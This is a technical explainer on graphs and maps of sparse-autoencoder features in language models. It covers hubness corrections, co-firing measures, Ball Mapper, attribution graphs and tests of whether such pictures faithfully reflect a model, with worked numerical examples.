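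In another of the tests, the hubs weren't errors. Nielsen and colleagues listed the model's ten most probable next tokens for each fragment, and the hubs were commas and words such as "the" and "and". On one set of texts, Pythia's top prediction was right 39% of the time when it was a hub, compared with 28% for other tokens. A graph of these links would correctly show that "the" can follow many contexts, but "the" would have many links because it is a frequent word, not because it is a general concept.

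### Telling a general concept from a junk hub

In the five-concept example, "animal" is a hub because its vector contains only what all the animals share, so it lies near their average. A junk hub similarly lies near the average of the whole dataset. We can see both kinds of hub in one graph by adding 95 unrelated words, each a vector of length 1 on its own axis, and one junk vector of length 0.1 on another axis.

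The 95 unrelated words are 1.41 apart from each other but only 1.005 from the junk vector. If each word points to its single nearest neighbour by Euclidean distance, all 95 point to the junk vector and the four animals point to "animal". The graph then has two stars, and the larger one is centred on the meaningless junk vector.

Cosine removes the junk star here because the junk vector is at right angles to every word. The threshold of 0.6 then leaves only the star around "animal". However, real activations often seem to share a common vector. If we add the same vector of length 3 to all the vectors here, the junk vector has a cosine of 0.95 with each unrelated word, while those words have 0.90 with one another, so the junk vector becomes a hub again. Subtracting the mean first brings these cosines back to about zero. A shared vector may partly explain why cosine alone left large hubs in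 OPT and Llama.

Researchers have also developed corrections for hubness itself. Schnitzer, Flexer and colleagues (2012), in *Local and Global Scaling Reduce Hubs in Space*, start from the fact that a hub may be the nearest neighbour of thousands of points but has only k nearest neighbours of its own. Their corrections favour pairs in which each point is close by the other's standards. The first, local scaling, divides the distance d between two points by their typical distances to their neighbours:

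corrected distance = d / √(μₓ μᵧ)

where μₓ is the average distance from x to its k nearest neighbours. The second, mutual proximity, is the share of all points that are farther from x than y is and also farther from y than x is. A high value means that x and y are close. On many public datasets, both corrections reduced hubness and improved classification by nearest neighbours.

*Hubness Reduction Improves Sentence-BERT Semantic Spaces* (2023) tested such corrections on Sentence-BERT, a family of models that turn sentences into vectors. Some versions had strong hubs even after training on large amounts of data. For versions with a skewness above 2.5, mutual proximity combined with a step that gives every coordinate a bell-curve distribution lowered classification error in all but three cases.

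In pictures of concepts, neither correction can tell a meaningful star from a junk one, because neither uses what the vectors mean. In the example with 101 vectors, local scaling with four neighbours changes the distance from "cat" to "animal" to 0.90 and the distance from "cat" to "dog" to 1.06. "Animal" is still closer to "cat" than "dog" is, so its star remains, but the star joining the junk vector to the unrelated words remains too. Mutual proximity gives the "cat" and "animal" pair the same value as the "cat" and "dog" pair, 96/101, so the star around "animal" disappears. The star around the junk vector disappears for the same reason.

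The neighbours are more informative. A star marks a general concept if its outer nodes are examples of the centre and unrelated words attach elsewhere, as the 95 words do here. If words on every topic point to the same node, the star comes from hubness or frequency. A graph of only a general word and its examples can't show the difference, because it contains no unrelated words.

### Counting which features fire together

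A co-firing graph takes its lines from a table of counts instead of from directions. Suppose one feature fires on every weekday name and another only on "Monday". In 1,000 tokens from a calendar, the invented counts are:

| | "Monday" feature fires | "Monday" feature doesn't fire |
|---|---|---|
| "weekday" feature fires | 10 | 60 |
| "weekday" feature doesn't fire | 0 | 930 |

With the formula for the phi coefficient that we used for feature maps,

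φ = (10 × 930 − 60 × 0) / √(70 × 930 × 10 × 990) = 0.37

A "Tuesday" feature also fires on 10 tokens, but never on the same token as "Monday", so φ for these two is (0 × 980 − 10 × 10) / (10 × 990) = −0.01. If each day has its own feature, a threshold of 0.3 gives a star-shaped graph with "weekday" in the centre, linked to each of the seven day features.

Li and colleagues compared phi with other measures, which can give very different graphs. Besides Jaccard similarity, these measures include the Dice coefficient, which divides twice the number of shared tokens by the sum of the two features' counts, and the overlap coefficient, which divides the number of shared tokens by the smaller count. Another is simple matching, the share of tokens on which both features fire or neither does.

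| Measure | "weekday" and "Monday" | "Monday" and "Tuesday" |
|---|---|---|
| Phi | 0.37 | −0.01 |
| Jaccard | 0.14 | 0 |
| Dice | 0.25 | 0 |
| Overlap | 1 | 0 |
| Simple matching | 0.94 | 0.98 |

Simple matching gives the opposite result. With a threshold of 0.95, it joins the seven days to one another and leaves "weekday" unconnected, because two rare features are both inactive on nearly every token. The overlap coefficient is instead biased toward common features. A feature that fires on almost every token has an overlap near 1 with every other feature, so it becomes a hub.

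Counting what fires together in each block of text, instead of on each token, can also add lines between the days and fill in the star-shaped graph.

Instead of picking a threshold by hand, researchers can compare the counts with chance. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026), which examines models trained on data from single cells, uses pointwise mutual information:

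PMI = log₂( P(both fire) / (P(first fires) × P(second fires)) )

For "weekday" and "Monday", the PMI is log₂(0.01 / 0.0007), or 3.8, so they fire together about 14 times as often as unrelated features would. The study counted firing at about four million positions and kept a line only if shuffled data had less than a 0.001 probability of producing a PMI that high. This is a better basis for drawing a line than a round-number cutoff, but some accidental lines can remain. A list of 16,000 features has 128 million pairs, and a test with that error rate would pass about 128,000 unrelated ones. PMI also gives very high values to rare features. Two features that each fire only once, at the same position out of four million, have a PMI of 22.

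Conditional probability, unlike these measures, shows which of two features is more general. "Weekday" fires every time "Monday" does, for example, but "Monday" fires on only 14% of the tokens where "weekday" does. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) uses this asymmetry to build a hierarchy from 500,000 samples from a dataset of captioned images. It discards features that fire on fewer than 20 samples, then makes one feature the parent of another if it fires on at least 90% of the samples where the other does. Finally, it removes small isolated pieces, which are usually noise, and redundant lines, such as a direct line from "animal" to "cat" when "animal" already leads to "mammal" and "mammal" to "cat".

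The same procedure normally produces an empty graph for MP-SAEs, a type of SAE that can keep features with similar directions from firing together. The choice of SAE can therefore determine whether there is any hierarchy to draw.

In some of these graphs, the nodes are tokens rather than concepts. *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs* (2026) draws a separate graph for each feature of an SAE trained on GPT-2 Small. Each graph contains the tokens that occur most often near the feature's strong activations, with lines joining tokens found close together. Comparing the shapes of these graphs grouped features for punctuation and for code-like templates that comparing the features' directions had not grouped. A star shape in one of these graphs shows which tokens occur together in the text that activates the feature.

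### The stars in GPT-2 Small and Gemma

Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom built co-firing graphs for SAEs trained on GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2b. They counted how often each pair of features was active on the same token and converted the counts to Jaccard similarity. In the resulting graph, most features had a huge number of weak lines. To break it up, they searched for the threshold at which the largest connected group had no more than 200 features, so they chose the threshold to limit group size, not by testing which lines were real. In Gemma, this search first gave a very high threshold because so many features fired together on the marker at the start of a text. They then left such markers out of the counts.

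Layer 0 of GPT-2 Small contains a star much like the invented one. Seven outer features each respond to one day of the week, and an eighth, the hub, is connected to them. The hub fires mainly on weekday names with no space before them, as at the start of a line, although its position suggests the label "weekday". GPT-2 treats "Monday" with and without a preceding space as two different tokens. The outer feature identifies the day in both cases, and the hub indicates that the space is missing. Viewed alone, the hub looked like another "Tuesday" feature, so neither its own label nor its position in the star was enough to identify its role.

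This star shape follows from the counts. Two days never fall on the same token, so the seven outer features have no lines to one another. Any feature that fires on some tokens of each day becomes a hub, whether it responds to weekdays in general, to a missing space or to a capital letter. Clarke and colleagues found similar hubs that distinguish American from British spelling, words ending in "-ist" from words ending in "-ism", and "German" from "Germans".

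A star in layer 12 of Gemma fits the usual reading better, since its hub does seem to represent what a group of phrases have in common. The star's features fire on the word "of" in phrases about amounts. The hub is active in every case, and the outer features distinguish phrases such as "one of", "some of" and "all of". Their strengths also combine sensibly. In "many of", the feature for "some of" is stronger than the one for "all of", and in "almost all of" it is weaker.

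To see how a group's features work together, Clarke and colleagues collected texts that activate the group and applied PCA to the features' activation strengths. The second and third components arranged the weekdays in order around a ring. The graph does not show this order, and Clarke and colleagues warn that the positions of nodes in their graphs are unrelated to positions in the PCA plots, as we would expect from a force-directed layout.

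Missing lines are also hard to interpret. The star for months has no line to May, even though the SAE has a feature for May. In Gemma, one group of features responds to the number words from "two" to "ten" but not to "one". When Clarke and colleagues trained a probe to detect number words, the feature closest to it in direction was the one for "one". That feature rarely fired with the others, so the co-firing graph leaves it out, but a similarity graph might include it.

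The groups also depend on the size of the SAE. Clarke and colleagues compared SAEs with between 768 and 49,152 features for one layer of GPT-2 Small. As the number of features increased, features fired together less often and the groups shrank. They suggest that a small SAE has to combine general features where a large one can use a single specific feature, so some of the lines may reflect a shortage of features rather than a relation inside the model. They found their examples by looking through the groups for ones that made sense (in Gemma, only groups of five to seven features), so the examples show that meaningful stars exist but not how common they are.

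### Mapper and Ball Mapper

The graphs so far have one node per concept. Mapper, a method from topological data analysis, uses a node for each small cluster of points. It gives every point a number, such as its position along the first principal component, and covers the range of numbers with overlapping intervals. It then clusters the points in each interval, draws a node for every cluster, and joins two nodes if their clusters share a point. For points around a circle, the leftmost interval contains one cluster, the middle interval contains one at the top and one at the bottom, and the rightmost contains one, so the graph is a ring of four nodes.

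Ball Mapper is a simpler variant with one main setting, a radius. The program picks a point and collects every point within that radius into a ball. It then picks a point that isn't yet in any ball and does the same, until the balls cover the whole dataset. Each ball becomes a node, and a line connects two nodes if their balls share a point.

If distance is measured as 1 minus the cosine, "animal" is 0.29 from each of the other four concepts, and those four are 0.5 from one another. With a radius of 0.25, every concept has its own ball and the graph has no lines. With a radius of 0.5, one ball contains everything. With a radius of 0.3, the result depends on which concept the program starts from. If it starts from "animal", the first ball contains all five concepts and the graph is a single dot. If it starts from "cat", the first ball contains "cat" and "animal", and "dog", "fish" and "bird"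 then each get a ball that also contains "animal". This graph has four nodes, none of them for "animal" itself, with lines between every pair because all four balls share "animal". No radius produces a star.

Yan and colleagues use Ball Mapper in a tool called SAE Semantic Explorer. They applied it to features from 26 layers of Gemma-2-2b, with a list of 1,448 everyday concepts in 53 categories. The program estimates a radius by finding the elbow, where the curve of distances between all pairs of features bends most sharply. It then repeatedly multiplies the radius by 0.9 until no node contains more than five features. Users can change the radius and the five-feature limit.

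One node in the graph contains features for sugar, honey and bee, and Yan and colleagues describe it as marking the boundary between food and animals. The link is plausible because bees make honey, which is a food. Another node contains a Fox News feature and "wolf", which we saw earlier were nearest neighbours in layer after layer. The Fox News feature came up in a search for "fox" because its written label matched, while "wolf" is beside it because the two features have similar directions. The Fox News feature may respond to the word "fox" in any sense, which would put it near another wild animal. But "wolf" could also be there because of Wolf Blitzer, a television news presenter. The graph can't show which explanation is right, but reading the passages that activate both features would help.

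### Whether these graphs are more faithful than UMAP

Yan and colleagues claim that their graph shows similarity more faithfully than UMAP does. Their example is a node containing three features for music albums. Two of these are nearest neighbours in the full space, but UMAP puts them some distance apart. They don't report how often each method makes such errors. A fair test would take every feature's true nearest neighbours and count how many each picture keeps together.

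Ball Mapper does have one guarantee that UMAP lacks. Every feature in a ball is within the radius of the ball's centre, so two features in the same node can't be arbitrarily different. If each has a cosine of at least c with the centre, their cosine with each other is at least

2c² − 1

The guarantee is only useful if the ball's radius is small. For c = 0.9, any two concepts in the ball have a similarity of at least 0.62, but for c = 0.707 the minimum is zero. A ball centred on "red car" could then contain both "red" and "car", even if the directions for those two concepts are at right angles.

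With a small radius, Ball Mapper can separate close neighbours. For example, four points might lie on a line at 0, 1, 1.1 and 2.1, with a radius of 1. If the program picks 0 and then 2.1 as centres, the first ball contains 0 and 1, and the second contains 1.1 and 2.1. The balls share no points, so the graph has two unconnected nodes, and the two closest points are in different nodes. UMAP made the same kind of error with the music albums.

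The limit of five features per node can also create separations, because each reduction of the radius makes the balls overlap less and eventually breaks a connected region into pieces. Yan and colleagues saw several small clusters in Gemma's middle layers where UMAP showed two large ones, and took this as a sign of diverse, specialised features that UMAP had missed. Some of these clusters may exist only because the radius was reduced.

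A path through the graph is weaker evidence than a shared node. Yan and colleagues trace a path from computer science to mathematics through overlapping balls. Each step joins similar features, but the small differences between them add up. A connected graph also has a path between any two nodes, including "sugar" and "algebra". The path is not much evidence of how the model relates the two subjects unless it is shorter than most others.

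The graph still needs a layout, and Yan and colleagues offer two. One places each node at the average UMAP position of its features, so the distances on the page include UMAP's errors. The other is force-directed and has the problems described above. In both, the lines and the contents of the nodes are more reliable than the positions, but the lines and contents depend on the radius and on where the program starts. The link between food and animals would be more convincing if sugar, honey and bee stayed together over a range of radii and starting points.

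## Graphs of which features influence which

An attribution graph is meant to estimate whether one feature helps to activate another, which similarity graphs and co-firing graphs don't show. Its arrows run from one active feature to another, and each has a size and a sign, because a feature can raise or lower another feature's activity. These numbers apply only to a single prompt. For example, "Dallas" and "Houston" might be close neighbours in a similarity graph, but "Houston" may not appear in the attribution graph for a question about Dallas.

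The best-known graphs of this kind come from two companion papers that Anthropic published in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains the method and tests it mainly on an 18-layer research model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024.

### Replacing part of the model

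Besides attention, which moves information between tokens, each layer of a transformer has a block of neurons called a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which processes the information at each token. Since single neurons serve many concepts, Ameisen and colleagues train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to do the MLPs' work with features. An SAE rebuilds an activation from itself, whereas a transcoder reads what goes into an MLP and predicts what comes out. The strength of a feature is

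a = JumpReLU(e · x)

where x is the residual stream at the feature's layer and e is the feature's encoder vector. JumpReLU keeps the result if it is above a threshold and otherwise returns zero. An active feature then adds to the predicted MLP output in its own layer and in every later one.

The replacement model is the original model with its MLPs swapped for these features. For the 18-layer model, the largest transcoder had 10 million features, with 88 active at a typical token. The replacement model's most probable next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues used only prompts that the original completed correctly with less than 80% confidence, so the 50% result excludes the easiest cases.

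A stand-in that disagrees with the original model half the time would be unreliable, so Ameisen and colleagues correct it separately for each prompt. They run the original model, record the difference between each predicted MLP output and the real one, and add it back as a fixed quantity called an error node. They also keep the attention patterns and normalisation factors fixed at their values from the original run. Attention patterns determine how much each token takes from each earlier token, and the model uses normalisation factors to rescale its activations.

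The corrected version, called the local replacement model, produces exactly the same output as the original model on that prompt. The corrections guarantee this match, so it isn't evidence that the features work the same way as the neurons they replace.

### Calculating the lines

Once attention and normalisation are fixed, everything between one feature and the next is multiplication and addition. The line from a source s to a target t has the size

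A(s→t) = aₛ · w(s→t)

where aₛ is the source's strength and w is the path weight. To find w, the program follows every route from the source's decoder vectors to the target's encoder vector through the residual stream and the attention layers, and adds up how much of the signal arrives. Routes that pass through other features don't count, because those features have lines of their own. The lines into a feature add up to its value before the threshold.

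Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The table gives a small version of the graph for this prompt, with invented numbers and one feature per concept. The "say a capital" feature makes the model more likely to name a capital next, and the "say Austin" feature makes it more likely to produce "Austin".

| Line | Source strength | Path weight | Contribution |
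|---|---|---|---|
| "Dallas" to "Texas" | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| "state" to "Texas" | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| error to "Texas" | | | 0.6 |
| "Texas" to "say Austin" | 3 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| "say a capital" to "say Austin" | 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| "Dallas" to "say Austin" | 4 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| error to "say Austin" | | | −0.2 |

"Texas" receives 3.0 in total. If its threshold is 1.5, it fires with strength 3.0, which is the source strength in the fourth row. "Say Austin" also receives 3.0.

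Now suppose we remove "Dallas". Going by the lines alone, "Texas" would lose 2.0, and "say Austin" would lose 0.4 directly and 0.6 × 2.0 = 1.2 through "Texas", leaving "say Austin" at 1.4. But "Texas" would have only 1.0 left, which is below its threshold, so it would switch off completely and "say Austin" would drop to 0.8. The lines add up exactly for the original prompt, but they only approximate the effects of a change.

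The graph that Lindsey and colleagues found in Haiku has the same general shape. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, features for the word "capital" activate "say a capital" features, and both paths lead to "say Austin". Positive lines also run directly from "Dallas" to "Austin". The graph therefore suggests that the model reasons in two steps and also uses a shortcut, which it might have learned from seeing the two cities mentioned together. A similarity graph might join Dallas, Texas and Austin in a triangle, but it couldn't separate the two-step route from the shortcut.

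### Pruning and grouping

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of lines. To decide what to keep, the program measures each node's influence on the output over routes of every length. It ignores the signs of the lines and divides each line by the total entering the same node, so that every node's inputs add up to 1. If A is the table of these shares, the total influence is

B = A + A² + A³ + …

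where A² covers routes of two steps, A³ routes of three, and so on. In the invented graph, "Dallas" supplies 67% of the input to "Texas", and "Texas" supplies 1.8 of the 3.4 units entering "say Austin", or 53%. "Dallas" therefore has 35% of the influence on "say Austin" through "Texas" and 12% directly, which makes 47%.

By default, the program keeps the most influential nodes until they account for about 80% of the influence on the output, and then the lines that account for about 98% of what remains. This typically removes nine nodes in ten and all but one line in 500. Ameisen and colleagues call the thresholds arbitrary. For one prompt that asks for an acronym, they report the effect of changing the node threshold:

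| Threshold | Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

Completeness is the share of the nodes' input that doesn't come from errors, weighted toward influential nodes. Pruned nodes count as errors here. A stricter measure, the replacement score, is the share of influence on the output that we can trace back to the prompt's tokens. In the invented graph, errors supply 6% of the input to "say Austin" directly and 11% through "Texas". If there are no other errors, the replacement score is about 0.84.

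Pruning also affects the graph's overall shape. The program starts from one predicted token and keeps only the nodes that lead to it, so whatever the prompt, the lines converge on that token and make it look like the centre of a star.

The number of steps also depends on the method. On a prompt that pairs Zagreb with Croatia and asks about Copenhagen, separate transcoders for each layer gave a chain of seven Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder merged them into features in the first layer. This makes the graph easier to read, but if the original model builds up the concept over several layers, the graph doesn't show those steps.

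Researchers then group the remaining nodes by hand into supernodes. In a prompt about the "National Digital Analytics Group", three features respond to "digital" in different contexts. Only the word's first letter matters for the acronym, so Ameisen and colleagues put the three features in one supernode. A different grouping might make more sense for a prompt about electronics. In the Dallas graph, one of the features grouped under "Texas" responds to law and government in the state. The single "Texas" node in the published diagram therefore partly reflects a person's judgement about which differences matter.

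### Steering the Dallas graph

Lindsey and colleagues labeled and grouped the features before testing the Dallas graph by steering the original model. They set the features in one group to a negative multiple of their usual strength and observed the other groups and the answer. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" but not "Texas". When they suppressed "say a capital", the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

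The researchers also took the features for California from a prompt about Oakland and activated them in the Dallas prompt while suppressing those for Texas. The model then answered "Sacramento". Similar swaps worked with places that aren't US states, though some needed a stronger intervention.

Some of these confirmations are less informative than they look. With attention fixed, steering a feature is almost certain to change the features it connects to directly, because the experiment uses the same weights as the graph. Ameisen and colleagues point this out and treat the later, indirect effects as the real test. The change from "Austin" to "Sacramento" is good evidence because it depends on computation that the experiment didn't fix. But it is better evidence for the direction of the effects than for their size, since the researchers often had to push features well beyond zero and usually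 chose the layer where steering had the largest effect.

A steering test on arithmetic gave a mixed result. For 36 + 59, the graph has one route for the last digit and another for the approximate size of the sum. Suppressing the features for the final 6 changed Haiku's answer from 95 to 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 but kept the tens digit. Suppressing the features for the final 9 should likewise have given 92, from 6 plus 6, but Haiku answered 91.

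Ameisen and colleagues also ran broader tests on the 18-layer model. For 20 prompts, they switched off each feature in the graph, one at a time, and compared its effects on later features with the influence shown in the graph. The rank correlation was fairly strong, at 0.72. In another test, they made the same change in the original model and in the local replacement model. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The differences grew considerably over further layers, so a long route through a graph is less reliable than any one of its arrows.

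### What the graphs leave out

Fixing the attention patterns can remove the step that a reader wants to understand. Take the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Haiku completes with "Sally". Its graph has lines from the earlier "Sally" to the output. The model presumably attended to that word because "Aunt" came before it, but the graph doesn't show this. In a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the prompt, but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct.

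Other omissions come from the features. When Haiku received a request for malicious software in scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so nobody could trace the source of the refusal. The graphs also leave out inactive features, even though the fact that a feature is inactive can matter. Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. To explain why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, we need to know what suppressed the "can't answer" features, but an ordinary graph doesn't contain them.

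Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even these graphs explain only a small part of what the model does. A clear graph for one prompt is therefore weak evidence that a similar prompt would produce an equally clear one.

### Estimating effects over a whole task

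Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, use a related method that estimates what would happen if a feature had a different value. They compare two inputs, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and measure the model's preference for one verb form:

m = log P("are") − log P("is")

The indirect effect of a feature is the change in m when the model is run on "The teacher" with that feature set to its value for "The teachers". For example, if m rose from −3 to −1, the effect would be 2.

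Running the model again for every feature would take too long, so Marks and colleagues estimate each feature's effect by multiplying the slope of m by the change in the feature. If the slope is 0.5 and the feature rises by 3, the estimate is 1.5. The slope may change between the feature's two values, so in their experiments they use slopes at ten points between them. They estimate the effects of lines similarly and keep nodes and lines with large effects. The SAEs' reconstruction errors are nodes here too.

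Marks and colleagues average the effects over many sentences of the same form, which gives one graph for a whole task. To test it, they replace everything outside the graph with its average value. If m(C) is the average score when only the graph C works normally, m(M) the score of the full model and m(∅) the score with everything replaced, then

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

On new sentences, feature graphs with fewer than 100 nodes explained most of the ability of Pythia-70M, a small research model, to match verbs to subjects, while neuron graphs needed about 1,500 nodes to explain half. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't quite fair, because a single error node can contain a lot of information. Removing the error nodes for the residual stream severely damaged the model's performance. Their most readable example, a graph for sentences such as "The athlete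 that the managers like", had 86 nodes and a faithfulness of only 0.21.

The features in these graphs can still help change a model's behaviour. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish professors from nurses, using data in which all the professors were of one gender and all the nurses of the other. A person then read through the graph's features and removed those that seemed to be about gender. The classifier's accuracy on balanced data rose from 61.9% to 88.5%.

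### Replications and automatic grouping

*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (Anthropic, May 2025) announced Circuit-Tracer, a free library that makes attribution graphs for publicly available models. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring model features, hosts the graphs and a joint set of replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind. Much later work relies on the library, including *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) and *CLT-Forge* (2026), a toolkit for training cross-layer transcoders. These projects extend the method to other models but share its assumptions. For example, *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that the lines in its graphs omit the features' effects on attention patterns.

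Grouping nodes by hand takes an hour or two per graph, and two recent studies try to automate it. Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, test how each feature responds to several related prompts. In the Dallas prompt, one feature of Gemma-2-2B fired on "is", so it could be mistaken for a detector of that word. In the other prompts it fired on "is", "the" or "as", always just before "capital", so they labelled it "say capital". Fixed rules then put features with the same role and name into one group.

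Their graph for the Dallas prompt had 1,182 features, and the rules placed 458 of them in eight groups. A human-made version of the graph had 21 features in five groups. Birardi and Paulo compared the two by trying to change the answers for the 49 other states to "Austin". Activating the automatic groups worked for 40 states and activating the human-made groups worked for 38, but activating random features never worked.

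They then tried all 2,450 swaps between states and succeeded in 72.8%, compared with 0.7% for random features. They left attention free to change, so these results don't follow from how they built the graph. However, a swap counted as a success if any of seven combinations of city, state and capital features worked. One of these combinations changes only the features for the answer, so some of the successes are weak evidence that the model goes through the state. The method did much worse on a task about painters, where 18.9% of swaps succeeded.

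Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, give GPT-5 mini written descriptions of the features and ask it to group them. For 97 of 100 questions about the capitals of states and countries, it found a group for the intermediate place, such as Texas. Doubling the strength of that group made the correct answer more likely, and switching the group off made it less likely.

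Patel and colleagues compared these groups with human ones by asking a language model to pick which of ten feature descriptions belonged to a group. It was right 80.8% of the time for the automatic groups and 66.6% for the human ones. This test favours the automatic method, which had formed its groups from descriptions. A person may have grouped features because they have the same effect in the graph, even if their descriptions differ. GPT-5 mini isn't given the lines, the layers or the token positions, and in arithmetic prompts its labels were too coarse to distinguish the steps.

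Two other studies apply attribution graphs to images. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends them to models that read both pictures and text, but still relies on human experts to find the final circuit. *DifFRACT* (2026) compares attribution graphs with co-firing graphs as ways to choose which groups of features to change when trying to correct the colour preferences of image generators. Groups chosen from an attribution graph succeeded more often than groups of features that fire together, and destroyed the pictured object less often. On one generator, SD3.5-medium, the attribution-graph groups still destroyed a third of the objects.

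### Why one prompt is not a map of a concept

The lines around "Texas" in the Dallas graph show only part of what the model connects with Texas. A prompt about Texan cooking would activate other features and might not use the line to "say Austin". A line can be missing because the target was inactive, because pruning removed the line, or because the influence passed through attention patterns or an error node.

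The same feature can matter at one token and not at another. When Haiku writes a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", features for "rabbit" become active on the line break, before the second line begins. Lindsey and colleagues steered these features at each token in turn, and the couplet's last word changed only when they steered at the line break.

A graph that is valid for every prompt requires separating the two factors in each line. *Circuit Insights* (2025) describes these as the source's strength, which depends on the input, and the match between the source's decoder and the target's encoder, which does not. Ameisen and colleagues calculate this fixed factor, the virtual weight V, for pairs of features in a cross-layer transcoder. It covers direct routes through the residual stream but not routes through attention, which vary with the prompt.

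The trouble is that millions of features share one residual stream, so almost every pair has some virtual weight, even if the two features never fire together. Ameisen and colleagues call this interference. For a feature in the 18-layer model that promotes the names of games, many of the largest weights led to features with no clear relation to games. To remove such lines, they multiply the weight by a factor based on how the source i and the target j fire in real text:

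V · E[aᵢaⱼ] / E[aⱼ]

where E is the average over many tokens. If the two features never fire together, E[aᵢaⱼ] is zero and the line disappears. If the source has strength 3 whenever the target is active, a weight of 0.5 becomes 1.5. With this correction, many more of the game feature's strongest connections made sense.

However, the correction makes the graph partly a co-firing graph. A very small virtual weight can produce a strong line if the source fires strongly enough whenever the target fires. Conversely, if one feature always prevents another from firing, the two never fire together, so the formula gives zero even though the influence is real.

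Restricting the graph to one subject works better. Ameisen and colleagues took 10,000 addition problems and kept only features active on at least ten of them. Most of the virtual weights between these features were easy to interpret. For example, features for "6 + 9" and "7 + 8" both lead to features for numbers ending in 5. Arithmetic is an unusually favourable case, because the researchers could run every problem in the chosen range and see exactly when each feature fired.

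For most concepts, it isn't clear which features should be the nodes. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found that each "say during" feature was active for only some of them. A general graph would need to combine such features into one node, but the groups that researchers make by hand are designed for a single prompt.

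## Testing whether a picture reflects the model

A picture can fail to reflect a model in several ways, and each needs a different test. The layout can misplace the vectors, a second run can give a different layout, and shapes that look meaningful can appear in random data. Even an accurate, repeatable picture can show a pattern that the model doesn't use.

### Comparing the drawing with the vectors

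The easiest test, neighbour recall, needs only the concepts' vectors and their positions on the page. It measures the share of each concept's k nearest neighbours in the full space that are also among its k nearest on the page, averaged over all concepts. A random arrangement of n concepts scores k/(n − 1) on average. With k = 3, a recall of 0.3 is no better than chance for 11 concepts but about a thousand times better than chance for 10,000.

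Trustworthiness also measures how wrong the false neighbours are. Let U(i) be the set of concepts that are among the k nearest to concept i on the page but not in the full space, and let r(i, j) be the rank of j among i's neighbours in the full space. Then

T = 1 − 2 / (nk(2n − 3k − 1)) · Σᵢ Σⱼ (r(i, j) − k)

where j runs over U(i). The fraction in front scales the sum so that a map on which every concept is next to its k most distant ones would score 0.

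For example, a map of ten concepts with k = 2 might show "dog" and "car" as the two nearest neighbours of "cat", when in the model they are "dog" and "animal" and "car" is the eighth nearest. If everything else is right, the sum is 8 − 2 = 6 and the trustworthiness T is 1 − 6/130, or 0.95. If "car" were the third nearest in the model, T would be 0.99. Neighbour recall is 19 out of 20 in both cases. A large map with random positions has a trustworthiness of about 0.5, so a score of 0.8 is only about 0.3 better than random.

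We can test how well a picture preserves distances by calculating the correlation between the original and drawn distances over all pairs of concepts. For the five animal concepts, the PCA view with "animal" in the middle of a square has a correlation of 0.81, and the view with "bird" on top of "animal" has 0.61. Both views keep 60% of the variance, so explained variance alone would not have shown which one represents the distances better.

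Even a perfect correlation doesn't show that a gap is wide. In the earlier example, adding 100 to the squared distances made the gap between two groups very faint, but any map has the same correlation with the old and new distances. This is because correlation doesn't change when a constant is added to every distance or when all the differences are multiplied by the same factor.

### Errors in the neighbour graph and errors in the layout

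A low score doesn't show where the error arose. Van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich (2025), in *Why Can't I See My Clusters?*, check the graph of weighted links between neighbours before t-SNE or UMAP places any dots. Their method needs a label for every point, such as "animal" or "tool", to define the groups the user expects to see.

The precision of a point is the weight of its links to points with the same label, divided by the weight of all its links. Suppose "cat" has links to "dog" (0.9), "fish" (0.6) and "catapult" (0.5). Its precision is 1.5/2, or 0.75. The link to "catapult" may pull "cat" away from the other animals.

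Recall measures whether the links hold the group together:

recall = TP / (TP + α·FN + (1 − α)·FN′)

TP is the number of points with the same label that link directly to this one, and FN is the number that don't. FN′ counts only those that this point can't reach even through a chain of points with the same label. The user chooses α between 0 and 1. If there are six animals and "cat" links directly to two of the other five, its recall is 0.4 when α = 1. If chains of animals connect it to all five, its recall is 1 when α = 0.

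If precision or recall is low, the problem is in the vectors, the labels or the settings, and a better layout won't help. If both are high but the map still splits the group, the problem is the layout. Van der Hoorn and colleagues found such a case in a UMAP map of 19,029 brain fibres from eight bundles. One bundle appeared in two pieces with another bundle between them. Its recall was high with α = 0, so its fibres formed a connected group, and a second run with the same settings drew it in one piece. Some of its fibres were linked to the other bundle, so the first map correctly placed the two bundles close together, even though the split was an error.

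A dataset of human activities had the opposite problem. It has six labels, but the links merged three of the activities into one group and two others into a second, leaving the sixth on its own. No layout based on those links could have shown six separate groups.

The settings can cause either kind of failure in the graph. In a test with three well-separated clusters of 50 points, a perplexity of 2 gave perfect precision but very low recall, and t-SNE broke each cluster into small clumps. At a perplexity of 68, both measures were perfect. At 149, precision fell to 0.37 and the clusters were no longer separate.

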